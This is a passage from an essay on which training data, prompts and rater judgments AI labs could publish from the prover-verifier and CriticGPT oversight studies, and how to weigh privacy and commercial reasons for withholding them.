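Only full release lets outsiders train the original models further, examine their inner workings and run tests the lab didn't think to offer. For CriticGPT, users' privacy is a strong reason against full release.

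A lab can provide many of the same benefits by repeating its method on an open model and publishing everything from that run, including the settings, the training curves and the failed attempts. Outsiders could then compare their own runs with a working example, which Kim and Lee lacked when their training was too slow. The open-model run wouldn't confirm the GPT-4 results, however. The prover-verifier game suits this approach especially well because its training needs no human ratings, so repeating it mostly takes computing time.

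A lab that doesn't want to release everything should start with the material its reasons for secrecy don't cover. For the prover-verifier paper, that means the 15,983 judgments, the solutions people saw and the verifier's scores. The default training settings may have had commercial value in 2024, but they probably no longer do. For CriticGPT, it means the critic's prompt, the full guidance for raters, the share of "flawless" answers that the critic flagged, and the ratings without the programs. The lab could then release a few hundred examples on public prompts.

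Readers can judge a lab's choice by asking whether each reason applies to each missing item. Stanford CRFM takes a similar approach in its transparency index. A company earns a point if an independent third party has direct access to its training data, and it can still earn the point if it withholds narrowly defined parts and justifies doing so. By that standard, user privacy could justify withholding the questions of OpenAI's users, but not the math raters' verdicts.
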